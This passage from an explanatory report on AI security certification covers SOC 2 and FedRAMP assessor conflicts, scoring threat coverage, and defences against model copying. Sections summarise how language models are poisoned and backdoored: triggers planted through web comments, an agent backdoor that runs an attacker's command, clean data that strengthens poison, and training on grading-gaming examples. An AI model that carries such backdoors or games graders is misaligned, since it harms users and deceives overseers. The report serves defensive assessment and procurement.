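DeepDelver also describes the process from the customer's side. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 when the customer considered a competitor, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a trial attack by hired testers) included. The software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks, all of which the customer could simply accept. Before doing any work, the customer could publish a "trust page" with a full list of safeguards. The list included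 a penetration test, but the company had only ever run a vulnerability scan.

DeepDelver examined 322 of these trust pages and reported that 321 listed the same SOC 2 controls. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver finds this hard to reconcile with Delve's claim that it customised its programme for each client.

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. In a video quoted by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), one of the founders said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve has also offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. It removed substandard audit firms from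 its network, and a founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short", according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university.

The central allegation remains unproved. Identical trust pages could come from a shared template rather than a faked audit. Delve has dropped some audit firms, which in effect concedes that some of the auditing was poor, but not that Delve wrote the conclusions. LiteLLM is also a weak test of SOC 2, because it is unclear how thoroughly anyone examined the company.

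### When the assessed company pays the assessor

Under most schemes, including FedRAMP, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had hired Kratos to guide it through the initial FedRAMP authorization and then to assess it annually. An assessor that fails a client risks losing years of work to a more lenient competitor, and a flaw it overlooks may never be discovered.

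Edelman (2006) saw the same problem in website seals, where certifiers earned a fee for each certificate but nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year. It revoked only two certifications in its first ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

In the GCC High review, a former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Kratos and an earlier assessor, Coalfire, had privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still recommended the service. The company says it stands by its assessment and would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet.

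FedRAMP encouraged assessors to pass on confidentially any concerns they were unwilling to put in their reports. People who worked with the programme said this brought out problems that the government might otherwise have missed. The practice didn't help agencies that had only the official report, and it suggests that FedRAMP did not fully trust what assessors wrote for paying clients. The GSA says that assessors should state such problems in a formal finding, and that being paid by the client creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards.

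Compliance-software companies like Delve can add a second conflict. An audit firm that gets most of its clients from one such company has reason to please that company as well as the client. KPMG, itself an audit firm, identifies undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in these arrangements. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns accountants that others could question their independence if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or if the company referring the work promises clients a favourable result.

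Several safeguards exist, most of which take effect after the audit. The accountants' code of conduct covers business ties with software vendors, and the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* advises accountants to examine the terms of any such contract closely. Accountants also review one another's work. The AICPA has been monitoring firms that use outside platforms to produce large numbers of SOC 2 reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Anyone who suspects that a firm ignores the standards can report it to the state board of accountancy.

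FedRAMP can discipline assessors too. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push back harder against Microsoft. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. Prosecutors can also act against people who deceive assessors. The Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors, and she has pleaded not guilty.

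Edelman proposed making certifiers legally liable if they fail to take reasonable care, and requiring them to publish complaints about the organisations they certify. Either measure would give a certifier something to lose by being lenient.

Before relying on a report, buyers can ask the provider who chose the assessor, whether a software company made the introduction, and how long the fieldwork took. They can also check how the report describes the tests. An assessor who did the work should be able to say which systems and records they sampled and what failed. Wording that would fit any company is a reason to ask for more evidence. For a government authorization, buyers should request any cover report or list of conditions.

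## Scoring which threats a set of controls covers

Even an honest and thorough audit checks only what the scheme requires. Buyers can compare the scheme's controls with a list of threats to see whether they address the attacks that worry them. People often report the result as a percentage called "coverage", but the same scheme can score 70%, 40% or 10% depending on what counts as covered.

The method has five steps:

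1. Choose a threat catalogue and note its version. Remove any threats that cannot arise on the platform, with a reason for each, before looking at the scheme.
2. List the controls in scope, using the edition of the scheme that the audit report names.
3. Match controls to threats. For each match, write a sentence on how the control would prevent, detect or limit the attack. If nobody can write that sentence, there is no match.
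4. Grade each threat as absent, mentioned, required or tested, going by the strongest matching text in the scheme.
5. Record the evidence for each grade: the clause, its wording, the reason and the grader's name.

For example, a rule on who may change stored training data matches the threat of poisoning, but it does nothing about web pages that were poisoned before the provider collected them. The grader should note that limit beside the match.

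### Choosing a threat catalogue

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as AI 100-2, catalogues attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text or images. It gives each attack a number and describes known defences and their limits. In a presentation, Vassilev listed compliance-checking products among the uses of the numbered index, so it suits this kind of scoring.

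Buyers still need to take care with the index. Model extraction appears only in the predictive half, so a buyer who scores a language-model service against the generative half alone will miss it. The generative half lists 13 different attacks on 20 lines, because an attack appears under each goal it can serve. Prompt injection appears four times, and indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text is in something the model reads, appears three times. A scheme that covered every attack except these two would score 65% if the buyer counted lines and 85% if the buyer counted different attacks. The web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins, so buyers should look for a corrected version.

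NIST's catalogue leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. It has only a short section on agents (models that act through tools), and NIST does not claim that the catalogue is exhaustive.

MITRE's ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how), and includes defences and case studies. Version 5.0.0 has 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 26 defences (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). It also began rating the evidence behind each technique. A technique rated "feasible", for example, has worked in a research setting.

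ATLAS changes quickly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 84 techniques. An unchanged scheme that covered 33 techniques would have fallen from 50% coverage of the earlier version, which had 66, to 39% of this one. MITRE (2026) has since moved to monthly releases.

OWASP's lists are much shorter. One top 10 covers applications built on language models and another covers agents. A third, for the add-on skills that agents can use, was still an incubator project in May 2026, so its entries may change. A list of ten is quick to score, but it leaves out threats that its compilers ranked lower, and these lists are not designed for older kinds of model such as image classifiers.

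Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, graded the NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues yes, partial or no on seven dimensions, including supply chain and harmful content. Each catalogue got one "yes". Counting partial grades, NIST covers all seven dimensions, OWASP four and ATLAS three. Cisco's own framework got seven out of seven, but one dimension, "unified integration", is a design goal of that framework, not a threat. ATLAS's "no" for agents and tools is also doubtful, because MITRE had added techniques on AI agents about three months before the report.

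For a language-model platform, the OWASP lists are probably enough to rule out a weak scheme quickly. NIST's catalogue is better for a full comparison because it covers more kinds of model and changes less often. ATLAS is most useful for looking up how a particular attack works and what might stop it.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant is considering a platform certified under a hypothetical scheme. The insurer picks ten threats and weights each by the harm it could do, with the weights adding up to 20. A drug company that fine-tunes a model on secret research data does the same.

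| Threat | What the scheme contains | Grade | Insurer's weight | Drug company's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model weights | A duty to check files, and an assessor who tries to load an altered one | Tested | 2 | 2 |
| Poisoned training data | A duty to check where data came from | Required | 2 | 2 |
| Recovering training data from answers | A duty to have safeguards against it | Required | 1 | 5 |
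| Revealing an application's hidden instructions | A duty to filter them out of answers | Required | 1 | 1 |
| Copying a model through its answers | An entry in an annex of risks | Mentioned | 1 | 4 |
| Finding out whether a person's data was used in training | An entry in the annex | Mentioned | 1 | 1 |
| Direct prompt injection | An entry in the annex | Mentioned | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Nothing | Absent | 5 | 2 |
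| Misuse of connected tools | Nothing | Absent | 4 | 1 |
| Overloading the model with costly requests | Nothing | Absent | 1 | 1 |

The scheme mentions seven threats, requires controls for four of them and tests one.

| What counts as covered | Share of threats | Insurer's weighted share | Drug company's weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least mentioned | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| At least required | 40% | 30% | 50% |
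| Tested | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All nine percentages are correct, and a provider would naturally advertise the 70%. "At least required" is a more sensible minimum, because an entry in an annex doesn't protect anyone by itself. The individual grades matter more than any total. Indirect prompt injection and misuse of tools, the insurer's two biggest worries, are both absent, so the insurer would need other evidence on them even if the scheme scored 80%.

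The score also depends on how threats are divided into rows. Leung and colleagues kept direct and indirect prompt injection separate, although they found that the two almost always occur together for insurance purposes. If the insurer merged them into one "mentioned" row, seven of nine threats (78%) would count as mentioned, and the table would no longer show that protection against indirect attacks is missing.

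### Common scoring errors

A grader can easily mistake a general control for one that covers a specific threat. Suppose the invented scheme also requires input validation, as FedRAMP does for Classes C and D. If a lenient grader counts this as a control against both kinds of prompt injection, the "required" score rises from 40% to 60%, and the insurer's weighted score rises from 30% to 65%. But a hostile email can pass validation because its text can be valid. Vassilev and colleagues warn that even defences designed for prompt injection do not stop every technique. A general control should count only if the scheme, or guidance its assessors must follow, applies it to the specific threat.

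Counting controls without weighing the harm they prevent is just as misleading. Five rules about access to training data may all address the same threat, while a single rule about payment tools could prevent the insurer's largest loss. Buyers usually have to do this weighing themselves. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring system for AI risks, points out that the EU's AI Act sorts uses into risk tiers but does not rank technical vulnerabilities, and that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no formal method for quantifying risk.

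Records of past incidents can help set the weights. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) found that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, while academic research concentrates on novel attacks. ATLAS's evidence ratings also help estimate likelihood, but a technique that has worked only in research may still deserve a high weight if the possible loss is large. It is best to fix the weights before grading, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a preferred platform.

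Other errors come from threats that both the provider and the customer must guard against. In the example, the assessor tests whether the platform rejects an altered weights file. That test would not catch a customer's employee who has permission to add models and registers a bad one. The insurer should therefore grade the provider's part and its own part in separate rows. If it counts a threat as tested only when both parts have been tested, the scheme's score falls from 10% to zero until the insurer tests its own part.

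Sometimes neither side controls the weak point. According to Vassilev and colleagues, usually no single organisation controls all the data used to train a large general-purpose model, because many datasets are lists of links to files on other people's servers. The provider cannot secure those servers, but it can check the origin and integrity of the files it downloads, so the grader should look for a control that requires these checks.

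### Recording the evidence

Leung and colleagues studied which AI threats insurers say they cover, but their method would also work for certificates. They checked 55 threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, in a grid of 1,430 cells. Three people coded each cell independently, using the same evidence and written rules for unclear cases. If the only evidence was a single press report, they coded the cover as unclear. Where they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

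They also counted a threat as covered if it was named in an insurer's public description. The actual policy might be narrower, so they call the result an upper bound. A coverage score based on a provider's marketing pages should be labelled an upper bound too.

A control may exist even if the document describing it is missing. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) therefore separates "insufficient evidence" from non-compliance in its analysis of AI incidents. A buyer who cannot obtain part of a scheme can mark the threats that part might cover as "not seen" and give the score as a range. If two of the three "absent" threats in the example were instead "not seen", the "required" score would be between 40% and 60%.

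Written rules also let someone else repeat the scoring. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises Microsoft's AI risk assessment for not formally specifying its scoring logic, and proposes rules that a computer can run. Such rules would give the same score for the same inputs, but people would still have to agree on what each clause of a scheme means.

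### What the published gap studies measure

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) grades five frameworks' coverage of several causes of failure as "full", "partial" or "none". ISO/IEC 27001 got "full" for data sovereignty, and the other four got "partial". ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and COBIT (a framework for managing IT) all got "none" for organisations adopting AI faster than they can govern it. A framework needs explicit controls or clear accountability to earn "full", so that grade is closest to "required" and does not show that anyone tests the controls. The study is mainly about public bodies whose staff bring in AI tools, and it is little help in judging how well a platform resists attack.

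*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* compares 480 AI incidents with three frameworks. In 77.1% of them, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. In 48.8%, the response aligned closely with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, largely because of measures for taking systems out of use. These figures describe how organisations behaved, not how many threats a framework covers. They also cannot show how often following a framework prevents incidents, because the sample contains only incidents.

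For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), five researchers went line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data-protection regulator's AI toolkit and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They logged a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. For instance, the UK toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but does not require it. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the findings, and the final total was 136 concerns.

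The researchers rated each concern for probability and severity, and combined the ratings into a risk level. They then calculated a "compliance-security gap" for each framework:

gap = (high-risk + extremely high-risk concerns) ÷ all concerns × 100

Madhavan and colleagues describe the result for NIST as the share of identified risks that its framework "fails to address". But the formula counts a concern as unaddressed based only on its high rating. If NIST fixed all 29 of the less serious concerns about its framework, its gap would rise to 100%, because only highly rated concerns would remain. A document that did not mention security at all might have no concerns to count.

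The percentages also depend heavily on the scoring. The table compares the published gaps with the ones that follow from the study's own counts.

| Framework | Concerns | Published gap | Gap from the study's counts | Gap if only "extremely high" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 69% | 63% | 24% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 75% | 61% | 0% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 80% | 63% | 10% |

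By the published figures, the UK toolkit is the worst and NIST's framework the best. By the study's own counts, the three are nearly equal, and if only extremely high risks count, NIST's framework is the worst. The paper's discussion gives yet another figure for NIST, 56%. (One of its tables also swaps the labels for NIST and ALTAI. The counts above follow the text.)

An inconsistency in the scoring rules might explain the difference. Under the formula, a concern that is "likely" and has the second-lowest severity is high-risk, but in the appendix's risk matrix it is medium-risk. If five of NIST's concerns, four of ALTAI's and five of the toolkit's have that combination, the formula gives exactly the published percentages. This is a guess, which someone could check against the study's spreadsheet of concerns.

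Two of the study's other metrics have similar problems. The "Attack Vector Potential Index" is highest when most concerns have the same root cause. ALTAI scored 0.51, the highest of the three, because 19 of its 28 concerns came from under-defined processes. This does not show that ALTAI is easier to attack. The "Root Cause Vulnerability Scores" are shares that add up to one, so their average always equals one divided by the number of causes. ALTAI averaged 0.33 because its concerns had three causes, and the others averaged 0.25 because theirs had four.

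Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) put the result more strongly in their workshop slides for *Security-First AI Governance*: "60–80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities remain unaddressed." The study did not measure this. That would have required starting with a list of high-risk vulnerabilities and checking which ones each framework addressed.

The individual concerns are more useful than the percentages. The researchers agreed closely on which passages were a problem, with scores between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but those scores do not cover the severity ratings. One problem they found in NIST's framework is that it does not define the term "acceptable limits". A grader who finds similar wording in a certification scheme should check whether it creates a duty that an assessor could enforce before grading it "required".

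## Checking for cover against poisoned data and tampered models

A provider can guard every training file and still produce a poisoned model. Access logs and integrity checks can reveal when someone changes data without permission, but poisoning may involve no such change. An attacker can publish a document whose content teaches the model something the provider does not want it to learn. The provider then collects the document in the normal way, and the stored copy matches the original exactly.

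The attacker often wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who guess wrong. After poisoning, it agrees with the wrong guess if the question begins with a short trigger phrase. The trigger works nearly every time, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a buyer who tests only ordinary questions will not notice the backdoor.

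### Following a poisoned comment into a model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a training set. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers inserted comments into stored copies of pages, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set.

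About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750, which is about twice the share of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia. Genuine comments passed the filters at a similar rate (7.2%), as expected, since the filters are designed to remove poor text, not attacks. The estimate comes from a single open set of tools, and commercial developers may filter differently.

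The table follows such a comment from the website to a working application.

| Step | General control | What it would notice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the comment | The website's login and spam rules | Obvious mass posting | A comment that looks genuine |
| The provider downloads the page | Encryption in transit, malware scanning | A page altered on the way, or harmful code | Hostile content in plain text |
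| The provider stores the text | Access rules, logs, integrity checks | An edit by someone without permission | A comment that was there on arrival |
| A training job reads the text | Approval of changes to code and settings | An unapproved job or program | What the model learns |
| The registry stores the model | Integrity checks on the weights | A swapped file | A backdoor in the genuine file |
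| An application calls the model | Access rules, logs, monitoring | A stranger's login or unusual traffic | A permitted request that contains the trigger |

The website's rules are also outside the scope of the platform's certificate. Even if every other control in the table worked perfectly and an assessor confirmed it, the comment could go unnoticed.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

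Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack did not work with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

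For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A rule that limited untrusted text to 0.1% would have allowed over 600 times as much poison as the attack needed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

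Treating 250 as a universal threshold would be a mistake. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack, whose success depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. That comparison alone does not prove that the share matters, since 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough. The length of the poisoned text could also matter. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments might achieve much less than 250 documents.

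Souly and colleagues also tested models of only up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) shows that backdoors are possible in models of up to 24 billion parameters, but not how many poisoned documents it would take to plant one in a much larger model.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

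Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave safely. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor introduced during pretraining would survive realistic versions of this further training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did test this, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then turned each model into an agent through three stages of clean training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once.

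The attack success rate was 92.7% for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest when the trigger could occur naturally on the victim's computer. It was 10.5% for the largest model when the trigger was unusual and the attacker would have to plant it. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

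Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, using poison that made models favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, also reports that clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

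These studies differ in what the poisoned data trained the model to do and when it entered training, so they don't establish a general rule about model size. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from 4 billion parameters. An assessor should not accept later training on clean data as a control against poisoning unless the provider has tested the finished model for backdoors.

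### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how testing a new dataset by training a model on it alone can fail. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered ordinary questions in German.

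The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training on the 5,000 examples alone for as many steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change.

In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always appear together, so a model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it mostly attributes the German to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this idea in a simple formula:

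L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains the trigger. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are p and n, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly the training method tends to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values the researchers chose for illustration, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Because the constants are illustrative, the match with the experiment is not independent evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without clean data.

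The effect was smaller for more harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on examples of gaming a task's grading rules, with an instruction as the trigger. When they replaced most of these examples with clean ones, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues used only two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so their work doesn't show how strong the effect would be in the largest ones. Still, the precaution is simple. An insurer that mixes 5,000 purchased sample claim letters with 100,000 of its own should test the model it trained on the mixture, even if a trial on the purchased letters found nothing.

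### Tampered downloads and unsafe model files

Conventional security works much better against attacks on the files of a finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malware in model files. An attacker can hide code in a file so that loading the model runs the code on the host computer. Malware scanners can look for such code, and Microsoft offers scanning for prominent models in its Foundry catalogue. A platform can also refuse risky formats. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a rule against pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened.

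Neither measure would find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights contain no code to detect.

Signatures let users detect files that someone has altered or swapped. The producer computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the user checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, nobody has changed the files since the producer signed them, even if the user downloaded them from a public library.

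A signature can't be used to detect changes made before the model was signed. If a company signs a model only when it publishes it, an insider could have altered the weights after training, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as possible after training and verifying just before use. An assessor can check when models are signed and verified, and whether the platform refuses a model with an invalid signature.

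A producer can also sign claims about a model, such as which datasets went into it or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. A company can also sign a poisoned model without knowing it. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee robustness, which depends on the training process and data.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for signing models of any format or size, developed under the open-source security foundation OpenSSF. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that OpenSSF's signing covers stored model files, not where the training data came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes using signed records to reveal tampering with datasets, but these would also miss any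 poison that was in a dataset before it was signed.

### Defences an assessor could check

An assessor can check data provenance by picking documents at random from the training set and asking the provider to show where each one came from, when it arrived and what has happened to it since. These records would let the provider remove everything from a source that turned out to be bad, though they would not identify poison. Graf and colleagues also suggest preventive uses, such as removing comments from web pages and giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. The assessor could test comment removal by putting a harmless marked comment on a test page and searching for it in the resulting dataset.

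Screening the content is less reliable. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, a filter that stops 95% of poisoned documents will still fail against an attacker who gets 5,000 to the filter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend adding checks on the model's internal workings and audits after training. Screening is still useful against cruder attacks, but an assessor should ask how much known poisoned data the filter caught in a trial.

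Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in a finished model without being given the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the data that poisoned them. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and its attention (how much weight it gives each part of the input). Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate.

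The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that models reveal their poisoning in their outputs, using a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test covered one backdoor and not the full scanner, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor.

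The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who only call a hosted model cannot run it and have to rely on the provider or its assessor. In a useful assessment, the assessor would plant backdoors in some of a set of models, run the provider's detection method on the whole set, and report the share of backdoored models it caught and the share of clean models it wrongly flagged. The set would need to be large enough to estimate both rates reliably.

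Since no check on data or weights is reliable, the provider and customer also need to limit what a backdoored model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, and suggest running them in an isolated environment with few permissions and requiring human approval for risky actions. General certificates are more useful here because controls on permissions limit the damage whatever the cause. If the insurer's assistant can approve payments only up to $200, a backdoor cannot make it approve one for $20,000.

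### The grade for general certificates

General certificates should be rated "absent" for cover against poisoning that arrives in authentic data. FedRAMP's indicators and control titles do not mention training data, and a company that chooses its own controls under ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 could pass without testing any model for backdoors. Controls on access and permissions reduce some of the risk but do not address what a model learns from the data.

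Buyers should treat C5 more cautiously. Germany's BSI says that customers usually need an AIC4 report alongside a C5 report to cover AI-specific risks, but that advice predates C5:2026, which has 168 criteria. Digital Policy Alert lists the new edition's added topics, including software supply chains and the separation of customers, and none is specific to AI. However, the audit firm Rödl (2025) described the planned edition, then called C5:2025, as extending the focus to AI. A buyer should therefore mark C5:2026 as "not seen" until someone has searched its criteria for training data and model testing. The new edition becomes compulsory only for audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, so a buyer may well receive a report based on the old one.

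The buyer can sometimes give a better grade for protection against tampering with stored files. If a FedRAMP Security Decision Record shows that the provider's integrity checks cover model weights and training data, the buyer can fairly grade protection against later changes to those files as "tested", because the assessor must confirm that documented measures work. Otherwise, the buyer should mark this threat "not seen".

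## Checking for cover against copying of models and training data

Controls that prevent tampering with stored weights and data also make those files harder to steal, but they do much less to stop someone from copying a model or its training data by querying the model.

Someone can steal a platform's weight files, train another model to imitate the first from its answers, or get the model to repeat its training data. How much each matters depends on who owns the model. An insurer that uses a provider's model loses little if a competitor imitates that model, but a drug company that sells access to a model fine-tuned on its own research could lose most of the model's value.

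### Theft of the weight files

Weights are files, so the ordinary safeguards of encryption, read restrictions and access logs apply. An assessor can test these by trying to download a model using an account that should not have access, then checking whether the attempt set off an alert.

Insiders are harder to stop, because some employees need to handle the weights. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A buyer can check whether a second person must approve any export of weights, and whether the provider limits how much data can leave the network. Transfer limits work best for large models, but fine-tuning often produces only a small add-on file, which could leave in a transfer of ordinary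 size. The drug company should therefore ask whether the provider's controls cover these files too.

An attacker may also be able to calculate some of a model's weights from its answers, without access to the files. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this work back to 2016, when researchers copied simple models such as decision trees through their public interfaces. In 2024, researchers recovered part of the weights of commercial language models. Providers can make this harder by limiting the numerical detail they return, such as word probabilities. The large copying campaigns that companies reported in 2026 collected answers and reasoning, not weights.

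### Why imitation passes access control

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In a "distillation attack", someone distills another company's model without permission.

Access control does not stop someone from copying a model through an account that is allowed to query it. The queries can also look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. The copying became visible only when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

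Many of the accounts were fraudulent, so better checks at sign-up might have stopped some of them. But an imitator can also use accounts it has opened honestly and paid for, breaking the provider's terms of service without bypassing any technical barrier.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported larger campaigns and named more companies.

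| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

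Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That period overlaps the one in the table, so the two counts should not be added.

Some of the counted exchanges were not simply training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of buying transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. A provider that looks only for suspicious queries would miss this, because the people asking may be ordinary users.

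Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In a smaller case, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it does not name the attacker or say how many accounts were involved. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

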